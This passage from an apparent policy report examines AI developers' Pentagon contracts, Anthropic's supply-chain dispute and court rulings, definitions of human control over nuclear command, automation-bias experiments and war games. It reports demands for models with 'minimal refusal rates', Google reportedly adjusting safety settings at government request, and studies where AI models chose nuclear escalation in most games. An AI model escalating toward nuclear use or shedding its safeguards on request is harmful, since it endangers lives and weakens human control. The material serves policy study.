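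OpenAI says a change of policy would not matter, because the contract "explicitly references" today's laws and policies. Howard and Versweyveld disagree in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), citing Supreme Court precedent and the leading treatise on American contract law. The contract's published wording supports them, because the sentence about human control refers to law, regulation and policy without a date. The wording does give a date for one Pentagon directive, but in a separate sentence about testing autonomous systems.

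Besides the contract, OpenAI relies on running its models in the cloud, keeping control of their safety features, and placing security-cleared staff alongside the military's. It argues that an autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud service doesn't provide. Restricting models to the cloud is a sensible precaution against armed drones, but it would matter much less in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where a program that assesses warnings or drafts options could run in a data centre. Protection there would depend mostly on the staff and the safety features.

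One of the released documents raises doubts about those features. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a version of the contract called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that seldom decline a request. A separate paper signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to that version. OpenAI replied that the document was a draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the executed contract, but withdrew the confirmation within hours. Because OpenAI's reply attributes the phrase to the Pentagon, it is fairly clear that the Pentagon wanted such models, but whether OpenAI ever agreed to supply them is still in dispute. The corresponding passage in the contract of 27 February is blacked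 out.

Google appears to have conceded more than OpenAI. Its April 2026 agreement also allows "all lawful use", and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If the report is accurate, the Pentagon could ask Google to stop its models from refusing certain requests, while OpenAI would be free to keep such refusals in its own models.

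Least is known about xAI, which reached its own classified deal in February. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, by DW's count, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Oracle later became the eighth. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 6 July that Congress knew little about the contracts beyond a phrase allowing "lawful operational use". She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms and how xAI's earlier terms differed. Her letter also quotes the Pentagon's aim to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments". That wording could apply to a nuclear command post as well as an infantry headquarters, but her questions about autonomous weapons do not mention nuclear forces.

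### What the contract terms would reach in NC3

The table gives an interpretation of how Anthropic's and OpenAI's published wording applies to the steps of a nuclear alert. Neither company has published its own interpretation.

| Step | Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and assessing an attack | Not covered | Covered only where American law or policy requires a person's approval |
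| Preparing targets and options | Not covered if people approve them | Covered only where American law or policy requires a person's approval |
| Deciding to launch | Probably covered | Covered, because the President alone can authorise nuclear use |
| Authenticating and sending the order | Not covered | Covered only where American law or policy requires a person's approval |
| Carrying out the strike | Covered if software both picks the targets and fires | Covered where law or policy requires human control |

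Anthropic's entry for the launch decision is only "probably" because its published definition uses the words "selecting and engaging". A retaliation system like Russia's Perimeter could release missiles with no person in the loop, but at targets that officers had chosen years before, so it is debatable whether the machine would have selected anything. Anthropic would surely refuse to help build such a system, but its definition wasn't written with one in mind.

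Both companies' terms protect the launch decision better than the steps before it. A President could order a strike because of a model's false alarm without breaking either company's terms, unless American policy required a person to approve the model's assessment first. The developers' contracts therefore have much the same gap as the Lima statement of 2024.

### What developers ask of governments

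In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also began to call for limits on AI development itself. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) describes essays, social media posts and speeches to the United Nations in which the companies warned that their most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to take the first of these steps too. Both men briefed the Security Council on 23 September.

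Six days later, their companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors.

Press accounts of these initiatives describe proposals on how companies train and release models. They mention none on nuclear command, though a speech could have referred to it in passing. An auditor's certification that a new model is safe to release would not show that it could judge a missile warning.

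Two critics think the companies' emphasis on existential risk is convenient. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was "deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today", including military AI that already helps to kill people. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, accuses the technology industry of dreaming up doomsdays while neglecting a real scare between nuclear powers. Their criticism of the companies' priorities is fair, but the worry about losing control of advanced models isn't obviously a distraction from nuclear risk, because a model that breaks into computer networks without permission could break into a military one.

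The developers' view of their own role probably matters more. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". OpenAI writes in its principles that decisions about the use of force belong to governments that are accountable to their publics and act within the law. A company that holds this view has some grounds for refusing a particular contract, but hardly any for telling the nine nuclear states how to command their nuclear forces. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, went further, telling The Intercept that it was "worrying" for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that are ultimately obligations of the state.

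Developers have knowledge that negotiators need, above all about how their models fail, and for now they share some of it with the US government in particular. The 2025 contracts scheduled "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" in which the companies would warn the Pentagon about the dangers of coming models, according to an extract in AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The stated purpose was to help the department "avoid strategic surprise". Khlaaf objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and would prefer independent assessments. Countries such as Mexico or Indonesia would have a further complaint, because they don't receive the forecasts.

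China would have its own reasons to distrust these companies as advisers on an agreement. In his February statement, Amodei wrote that AI should help democracies "defeat our autocratic adversaries" and mentioned Anthropic's support for strong chip export controls and its decision to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI gives priority to the United States and its allies. A testing standard written mainly by these two companies would look to Beijing much like the technological barriers it already objects to.

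## How do governments shape the developers' positions?

Anthropic and OpenAI settled their military terms while bargaining with the U.S. government, a customer that can also exclude or compel them. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest evidence of how a government uses that power, because the company's lawsuit made emails and internal memoranda public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, gives the fullest account. Much less is public about Chinese, French and Russian developers.

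Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon began well. American defence and intelligence agencies have used its model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, although the company's terms already prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing a new military platform for Claude, the Pentagon demanded an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause similar to the "all lawful uses" one.

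The Pentagon claimed it did not want either use Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that is true, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide which uses to allow.

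### The missile question

In early December 2025, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei whether the company's ban on autonomous weapons would make it refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them. According to Albergotti's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (2026), people familiar with the administration told the news site Semafor that Amodei said the Pentagon should contact Anthropic during the attack and check. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the contract the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

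Accounts of the exchange differ in date and wording, and the damaging version comes from the Pentagon's side. Michael later swore that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the military would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. The sentence the court quotes from his declaration does not mention missiles. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

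The two versions may differ less than they seem to. A company that keeps a general ban but offers exceptions has to explain how a customer gets one. Telling the customer to call would be a natural answer in a contract negotiation, even though it would be appalling during an attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view told Albergotti that the company had offered a standing exemption for missile defence, which would have made the call unnecessary. He does not report when it made the offer.

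This is the part of the dispute most closely related to nuclear war. Missile defence is outside NC3 but depends on the same early warning, and with missiles in flight nobody could wait for a supplier's permission. The Pentagon would not have needed Anthropic's permission anyway. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that once the military has installed a model, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. Officers could have used Claude and argued about the contract afterwards. The remaining danger was that Claude's training might make it refuse, a possibility that later became central to the appeals court's ruling in Washington.

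### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

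The Pentagon's threats to exclude Anthropic and to compel it contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Albergotti expected the Pentagon to compel Anthropic, which would have let the company comply and save face, but the Pentagon excluded it instead.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

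On the same day, OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon and accepted the clause that Anthropic had rejected. In an internal memo later published by The Information, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

The paperwork for the ban came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The Air Force also issued a removal order, which it later suspended.

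Civilian agencies had already started to obey Trump's post. The National Nuclear Security Administration, Anthropic's partner on the nuclear classifier, sent the company stop-work orders and told its own teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, also refused a request to use Claude. The dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and neither side had complained about the nuclear work it interrupted.

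### The California ruling

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and each led to a separate case. The California case concerned his action under section 3252 of the military code, which Congress passed in 2010 to keep sabotaged components out of sensitive military systems. It also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked all three measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

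Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that the definition covers secret acts. A supplier that openly insists on contract terms, and offers to help the customer move to a competitor, does not fit it.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's assessment listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to distrust it. Lin found that the government had also violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted.

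The Pentagon had also skipped steps that its own rules required. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company. The department was supposed to tell Congress which milder measures it had considered, but it listed none in its letters.

Two facts in the ruling are especially damaging to the government. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here." The government also changed its explanation. Michael first swore that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk of tampered updates. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was distrust of the company.

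The government replied that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. That is plausible for the loss of the contract, which Anthropic would probably have lost whatever it said in public, because Hegseth's January order applied to every supplier. But the order does not explain why he also tried to stop contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work, a step for which the government's lawyers admitted there was no legal authority. Retaliation is a much better explanation for that step than for the loss of the contract.

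Critics of the ruling focus on the Pentagon's need for certainty. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. His concern is reasonable, but Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, which would solve the problem for systems it buys directly. The government argued that changing suppliers would not address cases where Anthropic is a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael's assessment had never raised the point and that ordinary procurement rules seem to cover it.

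### The Washington ruling

The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Hickey's (2026) *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* explains that a company excluded under that law can go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The FASCSA exclusion remained in force while Lin's order blocked the other measures.

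On 25 September the same judges ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the majority's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that this training manipulates the product's design and operation in the ordinary sense of the word, even without bad intent.

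The court's majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic meant well, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would train Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. The judges also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

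Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions poses no supply-chain risk under the 2018 law, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority's reading could apply well beyond Anthropic. Developers routinely train models to refuse some requests, so most of them manipulate their products under this definition. The Pentagon would still have to find that a particular supplier poses a significant risk and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the court accepted those findings here without requiring evidence of bad intent, so a future Secretary would have wide freedom to decide which suppliers' refusals are dangerous.

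Both sides used AI's unpredictability to support their case. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judges concluded that the military could exclude the company that makes the model. Amodei had given much the same reason for limiting what the military does with the model, including keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons.

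### Why both rulings can stand

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 (2010) | FASCSA (2018) |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is bad intent necessary? | In effect, yes | No |
| Free-speech claim | Upheld | Rejected |
| Result | Blocks the section 3252 designation, the agencies' ban and the ban on doing business with Anthropic | Keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' Pentagon work |

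The courts reviewed different orders under differently worded laws. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions, which they cannot overturn because appeals from California go to the Ninth Circuit. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech, since the courts gave opposite answers on whether the government had retaliated. Both rulings can still formally stand, because Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which contain the most hostile language.

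The loss in Washington matters more for Anthropic's military business. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the government "only had to win once" to create risks for contractors. Other agencies may still buy Claude, and contractors may use it in work unrelated to the Pentagon.

Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The case was still open that month.

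### How the government applied pressure

The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic feared much larger losses through other companies. It estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers asked how the measures would affect them, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

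These figures come from a company trying to prove harm in court, but the government did not rebut them. It pointed instead to Anthropic's revenue growth that spring. Lin replied that her order was already protecting the company by then. But the Pentagon exclusion under FASCSA was still in force, so the growth suggests that Anthropic could survive losing military work much more easily than a boycott by every military contractor.

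A threat can also have effects before anyone tests whether it is legal. In court, the government's lawyers described the section 3252 designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had in public. They said contractors could still use Claude in their commercial work and even, under a general licence, as a tool for writing software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* by the law firm Wiley. By then some contractors were looking for ways to stop relying on Anthropic. The prospect that the government would use the Defense Production Act was also part of the pressure on Anthropic that week, even though it never faced a legal challenge.

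Secrecy also strengthens the government's position. Anthropic learned the grounds for its designation only after it sued. It also cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so it would have trouble discovering a breach of its terms. Since the other developers' contracts are mostly secret, a company cannot easily find out whether its competitors obtained a concession it was refused.

Anthropic's competitors gave the Pentagon its best alternative to compromising. A Pentagon official told Semafor on 24 February that xAI had already agreed to supply its model for classified work and that other companies were close. After OpenAI reached an agreement three days later, the Pentagon no longer needed Anthropic's consent. When only one supplier insists on a limit, the main effect is that the government switches suppliers. Switching would be harder if the leading developers held a common position, but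 they did not form one. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though only in a personal capacity.

Other supporters fear that the ruling will discourage developers from setting limits at all. In October, 17 former national security officials told the Washington court that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes "invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This prediction comes from a brief supporting one side, and it would be hard to check because a developer that quietly dropped a demand would have little reason to publicise it.

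### When the government needs the model

Anthropic also had some leverage. Trump allowed six months to remove Claude because parts of the government were already using it, and Michael was still sending draft contract language after the ban.

Anthropic's position improved on 7 April, when it announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills. It briefed senior officials, gave some government partners access and offered to help secure critical software. On 17 April, Amodei had talks with White House officials, which Anthropic called productive. Around the same time, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies' use of Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying it, according to press reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

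If those reports are right, the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, was deploying a new Anthropic model only weeks after Hegseth had ordered the company's products out. The deployment may not have breached the order, since the phase-out still had months to run, but it suggests that officials considered the model too useful to give up over a contract dispute. In October, the former officials were still citing the Pentagon's interest in Mythos as a reason to reverse the exclusion.

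This leverage gave Anthropic access to the White House and an argument in court, since Lin could ask why the government would collaborate with a supposed saboteur. It did not end the exclusion or get the Pentagon to publicly accept the two limits. It also depends on Anthropic staying ahead in a skill the government wants, and a competitor's next model could end that lead.

Suppliers might have more leverage in nuclear command, because a model that the military had tested and built into a warning network would be slow to replace. But Anthropic would still be unable to alter or withdraw a deployed model, so its influence would come mainly from withholding new versions. A government that foresaw this would insist on unrestricted terms before installing the first one.

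### China, France and Russia

The American evidence exists because a company could sue the government and gain access to its file. In other countries, the evidence is mostly laws, procurement notices and company announcements. These sources can show that a developer works with the military, but seldom whether it wanted different terms.

The Chinese state can direct developers in several ways. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and rules from 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Chinese chips made by Huawei, and that technical problems with the chips delayed the model. If the report is accurate, officials can influence basic engineering decisions, which goes further than setting terms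 in a supply contract.

DeepSeek's connection to China's military is less certain. Reuters reported in June 2025 that a senior American official had accused DeepSeek of willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services, and that the company appeared more than 150 times in Chinese military procurement records. The accusation comes from a rival government, and a procurement record can mention DeepSeek without the company's involvement, because anyone can download and run its models.

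DeepSeek's licences show how hard it is to tell whether a government has shaped a developer's position. The licence for some of its earlier models prohibited military use "in any way". In January 2025 it released its R1 model under a standard open-source licence with no such ban. Officials may have wanted the change, but a simpler licence also helps a model spread, and no public evidence establishes the reason. The old ban would have had little effect in practice anyway, because DeepSeek could not see what happened on a military server and would have had to enforce its terms against the Chinese state.

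France's armed forces ministry made a framework agreement with Mistral, the country's leading developer, in December 2025. It gives the armed forces and several public bodies access to Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. One of these bodies is the CEA, the atomic energy commission, whose military division designs French nuclear warheads. As with the American laboratories, this is not evidence that anyone uses the models in nuclear command.

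France wants a domestic supplier so that it does not depend on American companies, and it has few alternatives to Mistral. The threat of replacement is therefore weaker than in the United States. Mistral also depends on the French state, which is a valuable customer and has invested in the company through the state bank Bpifrance. Mistral may have raised no public objections because it had none. It seems to want military work, and in February 2025 it announced a partnership with the European defence firm Helsing.

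Russia offers the least evidence, because its developers have been silent and we can infer very little from that about what they think. The state owns just over half of Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat models, so the government is the developer's main owner as well as a possible customer. A group of Russian investors took over Yandex, the other major developer, in 2024, when its Dutch parent company left Russia. Western sanctions make both companies more dependent on the domestic market. Since March 2022, Russian law has also punished "discrediting" the armed forces, so an executive who published a statement like Amodei's could face prosecution.

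### What refusal can achieve

An American developer can refuse a government's terms and explain why in public, and the California ruling protects it from some kinds of punishment for doing so, but it has no right to remain a supplier. After the Washington ruling, the Pentagon can also remove a developer from other companies' military work if the developer trains its limits into the model. The exclusion did not force Anthropic to abandon its two limits, but they no longer restrict much of what the Pentagon does, because the Pentagon has other suppliers. Foreign governments should therefore not rely on an American company's policy to restrain the American military.

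The pressure changed Anthropic's position before the dispute became public. During the negotiations, the company gave up most of its restrictions and defended only the two it considered essential. Nobody outside the talks knows whether the restrictions it gave up included a limit on nuclear uses.

Neither court ruled on nuclear command. The parties did not argue over early warning, nuclear planning or launch orders, and the record does not show that Claude was ever part of NC3. But the designation would almost certainly cover NC3, because the "national security systems" that section 3252 protects include systems for the command and control of military forces, and the removal order covered all Pentagon systems.

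The Pentagon's reaction to a developer that set a limit on nuclear command is harder to predict. The United States has already promised human control there, but the Pentagon might still reject a clause requiring it. It banned a supplier that insisted on ruling out fully autonomous weapons, even though it said it did not want such weapons. OpenAI's contract suggests that the Pentagon would accept a limit that refers to the government's own laws and policies. A developer could probably get a clause on nuclear command in that form, but it would add little to what the government already requires of itself.

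## Can human control be defined and checked?

A contract clause that refers to a government's own rules restricts that government only as much as the rules do, and the nuclear-armed states have left theirs vague. Su and colleagues found broad agreement that humans should control nuclear decisions, but no government had fully explained which actions this covers. Without a definition, it is hard to count the states that support human control. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) lists seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having accepted human control "in some form", including Russia and India. Su and colleagues, writing ten months earlier, found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from either country. Russia's nuclear doctrine does not mention AI and would count as accepting human control only under a loose definition.

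### Four meanings of "control"

The narrow definition of human control covers only the decision to launch, and the broad one also covers the systems that inform and execute it. Neither definition specifies what the person has to do. A human "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" watches the system and can stop it. Tianjiao Jiang wants governments to define "meaningful human control", a phrase familiar from the debate on autonomous weapons. Participants in that debate stress accountability, judgement and the ability to intervene, but governments interpret all three differently.

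| Definition | What a person must do | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Launch decision only | Give the order to launch | A President who orders a strike because of one machine's false alarm |
| Human in the loop | Approve each critical step before it happens | Officers who have ten seconds to approve whatever the screen shows |
| Human on the loop | Monitor the system and stop it if necessary | A step that goes ahead because nobody intervened in time |
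| Meaningful human control | Understand the situation well enough to refuse | Whatever each government decides is "enough" |

The narrow definition is clearer, but the broad one also deals with false warnings. Since software already does some of the work, the broad definition has to mean that people supervise certain steps, not that they carry out every step themselves. Negotiators would have to choose which steps to supervise.

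Su and colleagues point to research that could help with this choice. It identifies features common to nuclear operations in every nuclear-armed state, including an explicit decision to use the weapons, high-level deliberation, and information from both people and computers. A rule could refer to these features without describing any one country's system. It might require someone to confirm a warning using a source outside the AI system before leaders begin to deliberate, and give that person the time and authority to reject it. In India, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, and an executive council supplies it with information. The narrow definition would cover only the political council, while the broad one would cover both.

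### What a signature adds

The numbers in this example are made up and do not describe any real warning system. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. A warning system never misses an attack, but it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 1%.

Over 10 million such days, there would be about 100 attacks, all of which would set off the alarm, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 100 of the 10,100 alarms would be real. In general, if *p* is the chance of an attack and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is *p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

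The table shows what happens when an officer waits for a second sensor to confirm the alarm. The second sensor also never misses an attack, and its false-alarm rate is 1 in 100.

| What reports an attack | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning system alone | 100 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| The system and a second display fed by the same model | 100 | 10,000 | About 1% |
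| The system and an independent sensor | 100 | 100 | About 50% |
| The system and a sensor that shares a tenth of its faults | 100 | 1,090 | About 8% |

The last row is the most worrying for designers. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that triggers both sensors, the second sensor loses most of its benefit. Two warning tools trained on the same data or built on the same developer's model could easily share such faults, even if they appear as separate systems on an organisation chart.

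If the officer sees only what the model produces, the officer's approval is no better a check than the second display. Even a careful officer cannot tell the 100 real alarms from the 10,000 false ones by looking at the screen. A person helps by using information that the machine lacks. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm partly because it showed only a handful of missiles, and he expected a real American attack to involve far more.

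The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack that day might be 1 in 1,000. The first alarm would then be real about half the time, and one confirmed by the independent sensor would be real about 99% of the time. Judging the political situation therefore matters as much as the radar data, and an AI tool that misjudges an adversary's intentions could mislead a President even if every sensor worked perfectly. An article on the American defence website War on the Rocks (2026) mentions a report that false, AI-generated intelligence nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026.

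More time to decide would also help. A government that can wait for the first warheads to land will know whether the attack is real, while one that plans to launch on warning has to act before it can be sure. Su and colleagues think the danger of combining launch-on-warning plans with AI-generated warnings could create an opening for negotiations.

### How often people follow bad advice

Researchers can test whether people catch a machine's mistakes, but nobody has published such a test on the officers who assess missile warnings or on the leaders they brief. The closest experiments use a simpler military task.

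In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After some practice, each person classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

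Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching answers after receiving advice was not always a mistake, because the experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right. The most knowledgeable group was also small, since only 25 respondents correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. Across all trials in the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the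 comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials roughly equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people who had already answered correctly and kept their answer.

The cadets' result is encouraging, but we can't be confident that their training produced it. They took the survey three years after the public did, and ChatGPT came out in between. They could also check each aircraft against a guide, whereas a warning crew has no guide to what a real nuclear attack looks like. The cadets were about 22 and taking an introductory course, and no lives were at stake.

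Cadets in the experiment switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time) as when testing was still going on (4.6%). That makes sense if the testing is good, but a misleading certificate could do real harm. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of this kind with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Crews could therefore check a nuclear warning system least when it has run for decades without a serious false alarm.

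Telling officers to distrust the machine would not be safe either. Kahn and colleagues write that when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft and the crew rejected the identification. In 2003, however, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

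### Models as leaders and models as advisers

The best-known evidence about the models themselves comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played war games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

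In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used nuclear weapons, meaning it reached the rung for tactical (battlefield) weapons or a higher one. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and displays of force. Payne gives the same percentage for a separate measure, games in which both sides engaged in such signalling. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and random accidents built into the game twice pushed GPT-5.2 there from a lower rung.

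The rules encouraged escalation. The side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not return. Accidents could move a nuclear choice one to three rungs up the escalation ladder, and 86% of the games had at least one accident, so some of the nuclear use may not have been deliberate. No people played under the same rules, so the 95% figure does not show that models are more reckless than human leaders would have been.

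GPT-5.2 reached the tactical rung in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. Still, a nuclear alert always has a deadline, so a model that seemed restrained in a test without one might not be restrained in an alert.

Payne's games provide little evidence about models as advisers. In the games, a model plays a leader who is trying to win, and the game carries out its choice. An adviser's recommendation instead goes to a person who can ask for alternatives, consult other people or ignore it. To judge the danger of an AI adviser, researchers would need to know what it recommends and whether the recommendation changes the person's decision, neither of which Payne's games measured.

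Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, come closer to the first question. They asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend an action to a state in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and making nuclear threats in between 8% and 22%.

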